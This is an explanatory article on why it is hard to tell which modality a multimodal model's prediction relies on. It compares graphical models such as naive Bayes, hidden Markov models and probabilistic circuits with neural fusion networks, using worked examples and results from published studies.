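# Interpretability of multimodal graphical and neural models: why it is hard to tell which modality a prediction relies on

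## What does it mean for a prediction to rely on a modality?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that makes one prediction from several kinds of input, called modalities, such as the sound of a voice, a photograph, a written sentence or a laboratory measurement. People also combine modalities constantly, and they cannot always say which one they relied on. In their survey *Multimodal Machine Learning*, Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency (2017) describe the McGurk effect, in which people who hear "ba-ba" while watching lips form "ga-ga" perceive a third sound, "da-da". What they saw clearly affected what they heard, but nobody could work out how much from "da-da" alone.

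The same difficulty arises with a model that predicts a person's mood from voice and face. To explain the survey's claim about which models let an observer see what each modality contributed, we first need to define some terms.

### How models combine modalities

Fusion combines several modalities to make one prediction, and designers can put it at different points. For example, a system might price a used car from photographs and a list of specifications, the task that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gave participants in an experiment. In early fusion, the system turns the photographs into numbers, adds the car's mileage and age, and passes everything to a single model. In late fusion, one model sets a price from the photographs, another sets a price from the specifications, and a last step averages the two prices or gives one of them more weight.

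Fusion can also happen in between, in a neural network's hidden layers, which compute intermediate numbers between the input and the output. Photographs and specifications first pass through separate layers, then meet in shared layers that work on the combination. Such a network can learn that a scratched door lowers the price of a two-year-old car more than that of a twenty-year-old one, which an average of two separate prices cannot express. *MILES* (2025), a paper on how to train such networks, calls this arrangement joint fusion and describes it as the most common one. However, the network no longer computes a separate price from each modality. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of medical systems, notes that late fusion captures fewer fine-grained interactions but is modular and easier to audit.

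How easily we can tell which modality a prediction relies on depends on both where fusion happens and what kind of model combines the modalities. An early-fusion model that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results is easy to interpret, because we can see how much each number contributes to the total. The 2017 claim compares two kinds of model.

A graphical model is a probability model whose graph shows which variables depend directly on which. Suppose a call centre wants to know whether a customer on a video call is angry. The graph could have one node for anger, with an arrow to "raised voice" and another to "frown". The model would store the probability of each sign in angry and in calm customers, so a reader could look up the evidence from each modality separately. Early systems for audio-visual speech recognition, which combine the sound of speech with lip movements,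 used larger graphical models called hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unobserved states produces the sounds and lip shapes over time.

A neural fusion network mixes several modalities in shared hidden layers before it predicts. Such a network would typically power an app that takes a photograph of a food packet and answers a typed question about it, such as "does this contain nuts?"

### The 2017 claim

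In their section on fusion, Baltrušaitis and colleagues write that graphical models easily exploit spatial and temporal structure, let designers build in human expertise, and "often lead to interpretable models". By contrast, they write that the major disadvantage of neural networks is "their lack of interpretability". They add that it is difficult to work out "what the prediction relies on" and to identify the modalities or features that "play an important role".

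Both halves of the claim are hedged, with "often" for the graphical models and "difficult" for the networks. The first half applies only to what the survey calls "shallow" graphical models, because the fusion section covers no others. An earlier section on representations discusses deep graphical models, such as deep Boltzmann machines, which stack layers of hidden variables much as a neural network does, and the survey does not extend its praise for interpretability to them. The survey is also more positive about networks in its discussion of alignment, where it says that attention, a mechanism that lets a network weight some parts of its input more than others, makes question-answering systems more interpretable.

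Neither half is supported by an experiment or a citation, and the fusion section defines neither "interpretable" nor "relies on". The complaint about networks has nonetheless lasted. *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha, 2021) still described such networks as opaque black boxes. Mishra and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that fusion obscures how individual modalities contribute to the output, and that task accuracy does not show which modality the prediction relied on.

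### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) adopts a common definition of interpretability as the ability to explain a model to a human in understandable terms. There are two broad ways to achieve this.

A model is interpretable by design when its own parameters and intermediate values serve as the explanation. Madsen and colleagues give decision trees and linear regression as the classical examples. If a linear model prices a car by subtracting 500 dollars for each year of age, that coefficient explains how age affects the price and is also used to compute it. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) turn this into a test in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. The interpretable parts must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output.

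A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. One such method measures how much the output changes when an input number changes slightly, and ranks the inputs by the size of that effect. Post hoc methods do not require the model to have a special form, which makes them attractive for networks that already exist. But because the explanation is produced separately, it may not match what the model does. Researchers call this match faithfulness, and they have to establish it for a post hoc explanation.

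Designing a model to be interpretable does not guarantee that its explanations are faithful. Madsen and colleagues warn that often only part of a supposedly interpretable model is interpretable, and they give attention as an example. Attention weights show how much each intermediate state counts in a sum. But in older language models, a recurrent network has already mixed information from several words into each state, so a large weight on the state at a given word need not mean that the word itself mattered. In effect, the 2017 claim is that graphical models often come with a built-in explanation and neural networks do not. Whether that explanation is a good one, and how far post hoc methods can make up for a missing one, are separate questions.

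### Four senses of reliance

Nobody can check an explanation of what a prediction relies on until "relies on" has a definite meaning. Researchers use the phrase, and near-synonyms such as "contribution" and "importance", in at least four senses. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* that existing approaches "conflate the notion of contribution itself", chiefly by treating a drop in accuracy as a measure of influence.

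*The modality carries information about the target.* The target is what the model is supposed to predict. This sense concerns the data, so it can hold before anyone has trained a model. In *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence*, Liang (2024) divides such information into three types: redundant, unique and synergistic. Redundant information is carried by both modalities, such as a smile during an openly funny joke. Unique information is carried by only one, such as a medical sensor that measures something no other sensor does. Synergistic information appears only when one has both modalities, as with sarcasm, where words and tone disagree. Liang separately asks which of these interactions a dataset contains and which a model has learned.

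A variable can be informative about an outcome even if the model doesn't use it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used a health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. One common method of dividing credit among inputs still gave body mass index a share, because it is correlated with inputs the model does use. A second method gave it exactly zero, and only this method measures what the model relies on. Chen and colleagues defend both methods, for different purposes. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation of the lender's particular model, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the data and may want credit to spread over everything informative.

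*Accuracy falls without the modality.* Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give this sense an exact form, which they call model reliance:

model reliance = (expected loss with the input scrambled) ÷ (expected loss with the input intact)

Loss is a measure of error. Scrambling an input replaces its value in each case with the value from another, independently drawn case, so the values look realistic but no longer carry information about the target. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference. The ratio describes one model, averaged over many cases. Another model with the same accuracy can have quite a different ratio because it may rely on different inputs. A modality can therefore be informative but contribute little to a particular model's accuracy.

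High accuracy on a multimodal test does not show reliance in this sense. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models of 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy. A small text-only model, trained on a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed, beat every frontier model on held-out questions and also outscored radiologists. These results are strong evidence that much of the answer can be inferred from the benchmark questions alone, but weaker evidence about how a model reached any single answer, because a model that can guess without the image may still use the image when it has one.

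*This output would change if the modality changed.* This sense concerns a single prediction, whether or not it is correct. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives an example where it differs from the previous sense. A model has to judge whether a picture and a caption match. Given a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat, it correctly answers "no match". Without the picture it gives the same correct answer, so the picture's importance, measured by accuracy, is zero. Yet replacing the dog with a cat should have changed the answer. A model can also rely on the picture but misread it. The answer is then wrong with the picture and probably wrong without it, so accuracy again fails to show the reliance.

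The dog and cat example also shows that "if the modality changed" needs to specify what it changes to, since blanking the picture and swapping it for another are different tests with different results. Some published definitions also mix the senses of reliance. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) measures reliance by suppressing one modality, for instance by masking regions of an image, and adding the shift in the model's output probabilities to the increase in its error on the correct answer. The shift measures reliance in the present sense, while the increase in error measures it in the accuracy sense, computed on a single example. A high total does not show which of the two produced it.

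*The model's internal computation uses the modality.* *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines the internal computation of models that answer questions about pictures. It uses 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes the correct count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counted correctly in 138 of the unedited images and gave the same answer after the edit in 131 of those cases. Those 131 answers did not rely, in the previous sense, on the detail that the edit changed.

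The network still contained information about the edit. Zhou and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's intermediate values. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar but wrong count, a probe at some middle layer assigned more than 50 percent probability to the true count.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the model but, as Gao and colleagues point out, this is a correlation and doesn't establish that the model uses the information. To test for use, Zhou and colleagues also ran the model on the unedited image, replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the edited image, and measured how far the scores moved towards the new count. The swap had almost no effect in the early and middle layers but a clear effect from layer 27 of 36 onwards. So on average the visual detail did influence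 the late computation, though it usually didn't change the final answer.

Only one of the last two senses implies the other. If changing only the picture changes the answer of a model with no randomness in it, the computation must have used the picture. But the ostriches show that a computation can use the picture even when changing it leaves the answer the same. The 2017 wording, "what the prediction relies on", fits these two senses best because it refers to a prediction rather than a dataset or an average. "Play an important role" is looser and could mean any of the four.

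### Three toy classifiers

A measure of reliance is easier to understand on toy classifiers than on real networks, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. In this example, voice and face each take the value 0 for calm or 1 for angry, and three classifiers each return an anger score of 0 or 4. EITHER scores 4 if at least one input is 1. BOTH scores 4 only if both are 1. VOICE-ONLY scores 4 when the voice is 1, whatever the face shows.

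| Voice | Face | EITHER | BOTH | VOICE-ONLY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three classifiers give a score of 4 on the input (1,1), an angry voice with an angry face. Because their rules are known, readers can compare a measure's output with what the classifier does. Later sections test each measure on these three classifiers first.

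## What can be read off a graphical model that combines modalities?

The call-centre model above is about as easy to interpret as a multimodal model can be, because its graph has no arrow between "raised voice" and "frown". The missing arrow represents the assumption that, once we know whether a customer is angry, hearing a raised voice doesn't help us predict whether the customer is frowning. Statisticians call this conditional independence given the label, and a classifier that makes this assumption about all its inputs is a naive Bayes classifier.

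### Adding up the evidence

Suppose that one customer in five is angry, so the prior odds of anger, before anyone looks or listens, are 1 to 4. Angry customers raise their voices in 60 percent of calls and calm customers in 10 percent, which makes a raised voice 6 times as likely if the customer is angry. Angry customers frown in 50 percent of calls and calm customers in 25 percent, a ratio of 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of everything observed, and conditional independence lets us split that ratio into one factor per modality:

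posterior odds = prior odds × voice ratio × face ratio = 1/4 × 6 × 2 = 3

The posterior odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. Natural logarithms turn the product into a sum of one term for the prior, one for voice and one for face:

log posterior odds = −1.386 + 1.792 + 0.693 = 1.099

The voice and face terms are weights of evidence, which are logarithms of how many times as likely an observation is under one hypothesis as under its rival. Voice accounts for 1.792 of the 2.485 units of evidence for anger, or 72 percent.

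Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, cite the statistician I. J. Good's result that this is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that depends on just the two likelihoods, gives the posterior when combined with the prior, and adds up over pieces of evidence. They also like that it separates the base rate from the evidence, since people are bad at combining the two. In a classic study of breast cancer diagnosis, most of the doctors overestimated the probability of disease roughly tenfold.

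Reporting the signed logarithms is safer than reporting the percentage, which is less robust. If the face ratio had been 1/2 instead of 2, the face would have contributed −0.693 to a total of 1.099, and voice would have supplied 163 percent of the total evidence.

The model also gives separate probabilities for two cases that are easy to confuse. If the camera fails, we drop the face term, and the probability of anger falls from 75 to 60 percent. If the camera works and the customer is not frowning, the face ratio is 0.50/0.75, or 2/3, and the probability falls to 50 percent. These figures describe the model exactly, even if its 60 and 10 percent are badly wrong about real customers.

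Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tried the method on a naive Bayes classifier for breast tumours, whose 30 measurements they grouped into 10 attributes. In one case the model predicted a malignant tumour because concavity and compactness counted strongly in favour, outweighing the base rate, radius and area, which each counted slightly against. They could compute these contributions exactly because the classifier already uses the probability of each measurement in each class. For a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, they had to train a second model to estimate those probabilities, so that explanation was post hoc rather than built in.

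If we read the scores of the three toy classifiers as log-odds, a naive Bayes model can reproduce VOICE-ONLY exactly, with a face term of zero, but it cannot reproduce EITHER or BOTH. In a sum, changing the face from calm to angry must add the same amount whatever the voice is, but in BOTH it adds 0 when the voice is calm and 4 when the voice is angry. A naive Bayes model could still get every yes-or-no decision of BOTH right, for example with a prior of −4 and 3 for each angry sign, which gives a positive total only when both signs are present. But it cannot express that the two signs matter only together. If voice and face remain dependent once the label is known, the split into separate terms also fails, as the next section explains.

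### Averaging estimates by their precision

Some models predict a quantity instead of a class. Suppose the call centre wants to know how angry a customer is on a scale from 0 to 1. The voice gives an estimate of 0.8 with variance 0.04, and the face gives 0.2 with variance 0.16. If the two errors are independent and Gaussian, and no level of anger is more likely in advance, the most probable value x is the one that minimises

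(x − 0.8)² ÷ 0.04 + (x − 0.2)² ÷ 0.16

The solution is an average of the estimates, each weighted by its precision, the inverse of its variance. The precisions are 25 for voice and 6.25 for face. Dividing each by their total of 31.25 gives weights of 0.8 for voice and 0.2 for face, so the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Its variance is 1/31.25, or 0.032, which is smaller than the variance of either estimate alone.

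The weight of 0.8 means that a rise of 0.1 in the voice estimate raises the combined estimate by exactly 0.08. The weight therefore measures reliance in the sense of how much the output would change if the modality changed. It does not show how far a modality has moved this particular estimate. If the face had also given 0.8, its weight would still be 0.2, but dropping it would leave the estimate at 0.8 and only raise the variance from 0.032 to 0.04.

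### Hidden Markov models and stream weights

A speech recogniser has to follow a signal over time. A hidden Markov model does this with its chain of hidden states, each corresponding roughly to part of a speech sound. It stores the probability of moving from one state to another and the probability of each observation in each state. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these numbers:

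P(states, observations) = P(first state) × product of P(state | previous state) × product of P(observation | state)

A speech decoder searches for the most probable sequence of states and turns it into words. The simplest way to add lip movements is to join the sound and video measurements at each moment into one observation. The model then assigns a single probability to the pair, which does not directly show what each contributed.

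The multi-stream version keeps them apart. Each modality, or stream, has its own likelihood in every state, and the model combines them with stream weights:

score of state s at time t = sum over streams of (stream weight × log-likelihood of that stream's observation in state s)

When all weights equal 1, this is the naive Bayes sum applied at each moment. Other weights raise the likelihoods to a power, so that a noisy stream counts for less.

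It is tempting to read the stream weights as the modalities' contributions, but this is a mistake. Yu, Zeiler and Kolossa (2020), in *Multimodal Integration for Large-Vocabulary Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, point out that "do" and "to" look almost the same on the lips. Suppose a recogniser has to choose between the opening sounds of these words. The video likelihood is 0.3 for both, while the audio likelihood is 0.4 for "d" and 0.1 for "t". Give video a stream weight of 0.9 and audio only 0.1. The score of "d" then exceeds that of "t" by

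0.9 × (log 0.3 − log 0.3) + 0.1 × (log 0.4 − log 0.1) = 0 + 0.139

The whole difference comes from the audio. A stream's contribution to a choice between two states is its stream weight multiplied by its weight of evidence. A stream whose likelihood is the same in every state cannot affect the choice, however large its stream weight, because it adds the same amount to every score.

To compare two complete state sequences, we can add these products over time, separately for the sound and the lips. The two totals show how much each modality favoured one sequence over the other. The rest of the difference in score comes from the transition probabilities and, in a modern recogniser, from a language model that scores which words tend to follow each other. A recogniser might choose "to" over "do" mainly because of the previous word, with little help from either modality.

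Stream weights can be misleading in Gaussian models too. Schymura and Kolossa (2019), in *Audiovisual Speaker Tracking using Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Dynamic Stream Weights*, track a speaker's position with microphones and a camera, using a variant of the Kalman filter. At each step the filter predicts the position and then corrects it:

new estimate = prediction + sum over sensors of (stream weight × gain × difference between observed and predicted signal)

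The gain depends partly on the sensor's precision. A reader can look up each sensor's correction at every step, but this requires the whole product of the gain and the difference between the sensor's reading and its predicted value. Halving a sensor's stream weight has the same effect on the update as doubling its noise variance. In the anger example, stream weights of 0.2 for voice and 0.8 for face would turn the precisions of 25 and 6.25 into 5 and 5. Both modalities would then count equally, giving a combined estimate of 0.5, although one stream weight is four times the other.

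### Stream weights that follow the noise

A fixed stream weight makes little sense when noise, such as a passing lorry, can start halfway through a sentence. Dynamic stream weights change from moment to moment according to measures of each stream's reliability.

Yu and colleagues used two kinds of measure. Some come from the signal itself, such as the blur and brightness of the image or the ratio of speech energy to noise energy, which engineers express in decibels. At 0 decibels speech and noise are equally strong, and at −9 decibels the noise has about eight times the energy. Other measures come from the recogniser for each stream, a neural network that gives every state a probability. One of these is entropy:

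entropy = −sum over states of (probability × log probability)

Entropy is 0 if a single state has all the probability, and 8.24 if the probability is spread evenly over all 3,784 states. Another measure is dispersion, the average log-ratio between pairs of the 15 most probable states, which is low when several states are about equally likely. A small neural network turns all the measures into one weight per stream.

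They tested this on sentences from British television with added noise. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Lip-reading alone had error rates above 80 percent, yet adding it with dynamic weights cut the average error rate from 39.8 percent for sound alone to 29.9 percent. At −9 decibels the rate fell from 64.5 to 49.6 percent, while on clean sound it rose slightly, from 14.2 to 14.5 percent. So a modality that is very inaccurate alone can still improve accuracy when combined with another, and how much it helps depends on the noise.

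These systems are only partly interpretable. We can see when the weight given to the sound fell, and we can compute how much each stream contributed to the choice of a state. But neural networks produce both the state probabilities and the weights, so we can't see why they have the values they do.

Even with ideal weights, a weighted sum can be less accurate than a neural alternative. In *Large-vocabulary Audio-visual Speech Recognition in Noisy Environments*, Yu, Zeiler and Kolossa (2021) replaced the weighted sum with a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Its inputs at each step are the state probabilities from all streams and the reliability measures, 11,609 numbers in all. For comparison, they also computed "oracle" stream weights using the correct transcript, which no real system would have. The average word error rates, in percent, were as follows.

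| Method | Added noise | Added reverberation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 27.8 | 23.6 |
| Sound and video joined at the input | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| Dynamic stream weights | 24.7 | 19.4 |
| Oracle stream weights | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Recurrent fusion network, past context only | 20.3 | 15.7 |
| Recurrent fusion network, past and future context | 16.1 | 15.3 |

In added noise, the best network made fewer errors than the oracle weights, and in both conditions it easily beat the weights a real system could use. Part of its advantage must come from context, because the network uses earlier and later sounds, whereas stream weighting combines the streams one moment at a time. The version without future context did worse than the oracle weights. In this experiment, the most readable fusion step was not the most accurate one available and did slightly worse than simply joining the inputs, but because context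 also played a part, the results don't show how much accuracy is lost through the additive form itself. Being neural was no advantage in itself, since a neural system trained from start to finish did far worse than any of these methods in added noise, with an error rate of 47.3 percent.

### Coupled chains and conditional models

Several other graphical models relax the assumption that sound and lips share one sequence of states. A coupled hidden Markov model gives each modality its own chain and lets each chain's next state depend on the previous states of both. This suits speech, because the lips often start to move before the sound begins. The transition probabilities show how each modality's previous state affects the other's next state. A factorial hidden Markov model also has several chains, but they evolve independently and jointly produce the observations. One chain might represent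 the words and another the background noise.

A conditional random field directly models the probability of the labels given the observations, usually through a weighted sum of features. A reader can still add up the terms that involve only the voice. However, the model doesn't assign probabilities to the observations, so it doesn't define what it would predict if the voice were missing. A naive Bayes model does define this prediction, because dropping the term for the voice leaves a valid probability model.

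### Credibility in probabilistic circuits

Probabilistic circuits keep this ability to leave something out but can represent much more complicated relationships. A circuit is a network of sums and products that computes a probability. At the bottom are simple distributions of single variables. Product nodes multiply distributions of different variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages. The call-centre model is a very small circuit, with one product for anger, one for calm and a sum that joins them:

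0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08

The first term accounts for 75 percent of the total, which is the probability of anger we found before. To leave out the face, we replace its two factors, 0.5 and 0.25, with 1. The terms become 0.12 and 0.08, and the probability of anger falls to 60 percent. The same replacement works in a circuit with many thousands of nodes if each sum node combines distributions of the same variables and each product node combines distributions of different ones. The computing time grows only in proportion to the circuit's size.

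Unlike the graph of the call-centre model, a circuit's graph only describes how to do a calculation, and a reader would learn little from inspecting thousands of sum nodes. But the reader can get exact answers to questions about a large circuit.

Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility-Aware Multi-Modal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits*, used one such question to measure what each modality contributes. In their system, a separate neural network for each modality gives every class a probability, and a circuit models these outputs together with the true class. The credibility of a modality is the difference between the circuit's prediction with that modality and without it:

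credibility = sum over classes of (P(class | all modalities) × log [P(class | all modalities) ÷ P(class | all the others)])

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A modality's relative credibility is its credibility divided by the total.

For the angry customer, the probability of anger is 0.75 with both modalities, 0.60 without the face, and 0.33 without the voice. The credibility of the face is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.60) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.40) = 0.050, and the same calculation gives 0.363 for the voice. The relative credibility of the voice is therefore 88 percent, although its share of the evidence was 72 percent. Both figures are exact and describe the same prediction. They differ because the share of the evidence is calculated by dividing up the log-odds, while relative credibility is calculated by comparing predictions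 with and without each modality.

The final version of *Credibility-Aware Multimodal Fusion Using Probabilistic Circuits* (Sidheekh, Tenali and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if the circuit's distribution is right, a modality's expected credibility equals the reduction in uncertainty about the class when we add that modality to the others. This connects what the model does with the first sense of reliance, the information a modality carries about the target.

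This guarantee does not apply to individual predictions. If a faulty microphone makes the voice network confidently wrong, the network can shift the circuit's prediction a long way, and voice will then have high credibility because the formula measures influence, whether good or bad. The formula can also miss a modality altogether. If voice and face always give identical outputs and the circuit has learned this, removing either one changes nothing, so both have a credibility of zero.

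### Accuracy and noise tests

Sidheekh and colleagues tested two ways of making the final prediction. The direct circuit uses the circuit's own probabilities. The credibility-weighted mean averages the predictions of the separate networks, weighted by relative credibility. They compared both with a small neural network that combined the same predictions, and with a weighted mean whose weights are fixed after training.

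The largest of the four datasets, AV-MNIST, pairs images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones and has 55,000 training examples. CUB pairs photographs of birds with text, and the version used here has only 336 training examples. NYUD (795 training examples) and SUN RGB-D (3,876) pair colour images of scenes with depth images. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

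| Dataset | Neural network | Direct circuit | Credibility-weighted mean | Fixed weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST | 72.4 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| CUB | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| NYUD | 63.6 | 57.6 | 68.5 | 64.1 |
| SUN RGB-D | 54.6 | 53.5 | 58.0 | 51.8 |

On the largest dataset the direct circuit almost matched the neural network, and on the three smaller ones the credibility-weighted mean beat it. This is encouraging, but neither version did at least as well as the network on every dataset, and the direct circuit scored six points lower on NYUD. The CUB test set has only 120 images, so a three-point gap amounts to three or four images. More importantly, the neural network had just two hidden layers of 64 units and received only the finished predictions for each modality. Neural fusion networks usually mix the modalities earlier, while details of the image and the sound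 are still available. The experiments therefore show that a circuit can replace a small neural network as the last step of late fusion, but not that it can match neural fusion in general.

To test credibility, they mixed random noise into the predictions for one modality of AV-MNIST and trained the circuit on the result. As noise increased in either the image or the audio predictions, that modality's credibility fell and the other's rose. On CUB, the credibility-weighted mean also lost less performance than the other methods as noise increased. These results confirm that average credibility follows average reliability when the circuit was trained on the noise, but they do not show whether credibility can identify a single bad recording in an otherwise good set.

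### When reliability depends on the case

A circuit with fixed weights has trouble with that task. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) varies the weights from case to case. One neural network summarises all the modalities, and information about which inputs are corrupt, in a set of numbers called the context. A second network uses the context to set the weights of the circuit's sum nodes. The credibility formula stays the same, except that both predictions now also depend on the context.

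The Conflict-AV-MNIST test replaces images of the digits 1, 5 and 8, and recordings of 0, 6 and 7, with examples of other digits. With 70 percent of these replaced in training and all of them in the test, a direct circuit with fixed weights reached 70.1 percent accuracy and the context-specific circuit reached 99.6 percent. On a similar version of NYUD, the accuracies were 53.7 and 61.0 percent. The context-specific method was also better at giving the intact modality more credibility than the corrupt one.

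The first gain is suspiciously large, because the context-specific circuit was slightly more accurate with every affected digit corrupted (99.6 percent) than with none corrupted (99.2 percent). The corruption itself probably helps identify the digit, since an image is swapped only when the digit is a 1, a 5 or an 8. Tenali and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions are synthetic and tied to particular classes, and that real sensor failures may be more random. They also compared the method only with fixed circuits, so the experiment doesn't show how it would perform against neural fusion.

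The credibility score has a subtler problem. When the circuit leaves out the voice, it still uses a context that the voice helped to produce. The comparison is exact for the circuit with and without the voice, but it does not cover the whole system. The system cannot run without the voice, because it needs every modality to compute the context. The extra flexibility removes one of the main attractions of a circuit, the ability to cope with missing inputs.

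A follow-up, *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, September 2026), avoids this problem. It applied the method to three versions of one language model, prompted to act as experts in medicine, physics and computer science. The context was the text of the multiple-choice question, so leaving out an expert's answer removed all of that expert's influence. The experts all read the same text, so they are not modalities, but the calculation is the same. The credibility-weighted mean was correct on 66.5 percent of the questions, the same as an ordinary weighted mean with fixed weights. The direct context-specific circuit was less accurate, at 64.8 percent, but its probabilities matched its success rate better than those of any other fusion method tested.

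## When does a graphical model stop being readable?

The sum in the call-centre model is valid only if voice and face are conditionally independent, and in real data they often are not. Suppose customers frown exactly when they raise their voices. Each sign is 6 times as likely in angry customers as in others, and because the two always occur together, their joint likelihood ratio is also 6. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the probability that a customer who shows both signs is angry is 60 percent. A naive Bayes model would multiply 6 by 6 and give 90 percent.

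We can still split the joint evidence exactly, but only by choosing an order:

log joint ratio = log ratio of the voice + log ratio of the face given the voice

Whichever modality we count first, voice or face, gets log 6, or 1.792, and the other gets 0. Both splits add up to the right total, and nothing in the model favours either.

This is a practical problem for anyone writing software that explains Bayesian networks, the graphical models in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) describe several solutions in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*. One method adds up weights of evidence in the order the user enters the observations. A system called BANTER measures how far each observation alone moves the prediction from the prior. Another, INSITE, removes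 one observation at a time from the full set. For our duplicated signs, BANTER's approach would give full credit to both voice and face, while INSITE's, like the credibility formula, would give no credit to either.

Kyrimi and colleagues chose removal because it accounts for everything else known about the case, but they acknowledge that it can miss influential evidence. Suppose an outcome requires two causes, and we know that one is present and the other is absent. Removing the present cause from the evidence changes nothing, so the method assigns it no influence, even though on its own it would have made the outcome more likely. The toy classifier BOTH behaves this way when the voice is calm and the face is angry.

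Sometimes a prediction can't be split into separate contributions from each observation. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that amounts to tossing two fair coins and asking whether both landed heads. The odds start at 1 to 3. Learning only that one particular coin landed heads multiplies them by 3, whichever coin it is. Applying both factors of 3 would give odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent, but once we know that both coins landed heads, the answer is certain. The paper concludes that an explanation has to present the two observations together.

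### Explaining away

Two independent causes can become dependent once we see an effect they share. Suppose customers raise their voices whenever they are angry or the line is noisy, and never otherwise. One customer in five is angry, one line in four is noisy, and the two are unrelated. The probability of a raised voice is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4. Since angry customers always raise their voices, the probability of anger given a raised voice is 0.2/0.4, or 50 percent.

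If we then learn that the line is noisy, the probability of anger falls back to 20 percent, because the noise is enough to explain the raised voice. Statisticians call this explaining away. If the line were quiet, a raised voice would make anger certain.

The order again matters, and this time it changes more than how we divide the credit between voice and noise. If we count the voice first, it contributes 1.386 towards anger and the noise contributes −1.386. If we count the noise first, it contributes 0, because noise alone is not evidence for or against anger. The voice then also contributes 0, because everyone on a noisy line raises their voice. Both calculations are correct and end at 20 percent, but in the first the voice and noise are strong pieces of evidence that cancel out, while in the second both are irrelevant. In such a model, how much the voice contributed depends on what else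 we already knew.

### Hidden variables

So far, every variable has had a name. If we delete the label "angry" from the original call-centre model, we record only whether customers raise their voices and whether they frown. A computer then looks for a hidden variable with two states that makes the two signs independent.

The original model is one solution. A fifth of customers are in the first state, where 60 percent raise their voices and 50 percent frown. In the second state, 10 percent raise their voices and 25 percent frown. In another solution, half of customers are in the first state, where 40 percent raise their voices and 40 percent frown, while in the second state nobody raises their voice and 20 percent frown. Both models predict raised voices in 20 percent of calls, frowns in 30 percent and both signs in 8 percent, so they cannot be distinguished with any amount of data on these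 two signs. But a raised voice multiplies the odds of the first state by 6 in the original model and makes that state certain in the other.

More signs usually narrow down the numbers, but we still can't tell from them what the states mean. A state might correspond to anger, a bad connection or a regional way of speaking, and somebody has to look at examples to find out. Speech recognisers largely avoid the problem because their designers tie each state to part of a known speech sound.

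Deep Boltzmann machines do not avoid it. Each hidden unit in these layered models is on or off. The connections have no direction, only weights that make two units more or less likely to be on together. Leaving out the terms for single units, the probability of a configuration is

P(configuration) = exp(sum over connections of (weight × first unit × second unit)) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible configurations. A multimodal version has one stack of hidden layers for images and another for text, joined by a shared layer at the top. Baltrušaitis and colleagues liked these models because they can cope with a missing modality and even generate it from the other one, but noted that they are costly to train and require approximations.

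The graph of such a machine shows its independence assumptions as explicitly as the call-centre graph does, but they concern hundreds of unnamed units, so a reader cannot compare them with anything known about images or text. Exact calculation is also infeasible, since even a single layer of 100 hidden units has about 10³⁰ configurations. Finding out which modality such a model relied on is about as hard as it is for a neural network.

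### The cost of exact credit

SHAP, a popular explanation method, averages over all orders in which the features can become known, so there is no need to choose one. It gives each feature the average change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proved that this can take a very large amount of computation even for simple graphical models.

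Their theorem concerns features that follow a naive Bayes distribution and a function that returns the value of one variable, the class. Even in this simple case, deciding whether a feature's exact SHAP score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the number of features unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result extends to every family of distributions that includes naive Bayes, such as Bayesian networks and the probabilistic circuits of the previous section.

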